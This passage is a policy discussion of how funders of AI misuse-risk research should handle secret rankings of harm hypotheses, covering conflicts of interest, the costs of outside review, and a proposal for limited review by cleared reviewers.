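Some funders will keep their lists secret, because a ranking of the most promising ways to cause harm could help an attacker. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. People outside University College London could see that its ranking of crimes had no category for AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, but a similar gap in a secret list could remain for years.

Another reason to review the ranking is that the people who make it may have conflicts of interest. For example, some may run uplift studies for a living, and an AI company may prefer hypotheses that tests of its models are unlikely to support. But people with a stake in the result may know the subject best, so it is better to let them contribute and have someone with no stake check the ranking.

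The objections to review are practical. Few people have both the expertise and the security clearance, and many of them already work with the funder. Each extra reader makes a leak more likely. Review also takes time, which matters when a ranking may be out of date in six months.

Reviewers also miss things. Diario TI, relying on another outlet's summary, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre checked Zero Energy's design without finding a complete route to the target, and AISI's own review overlooked the setup error. A funder can test its reviewers by planting errors, as SaferAI did.

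A funder can limit both the delay and the risk of leaks by having two or three cleared reviewers examine only the hypotheses near the cut-off and any that it excluded despite a high estimated impact. The reviewers should see the original estimates and the reasons for them as well as the final ranking, and should have the right to record disagreements that the funder must answer. The funder can still publish its criteria, its conflicts of interest and an invented example of the calculation, so that outsiders can criticise the method without seeing the list.
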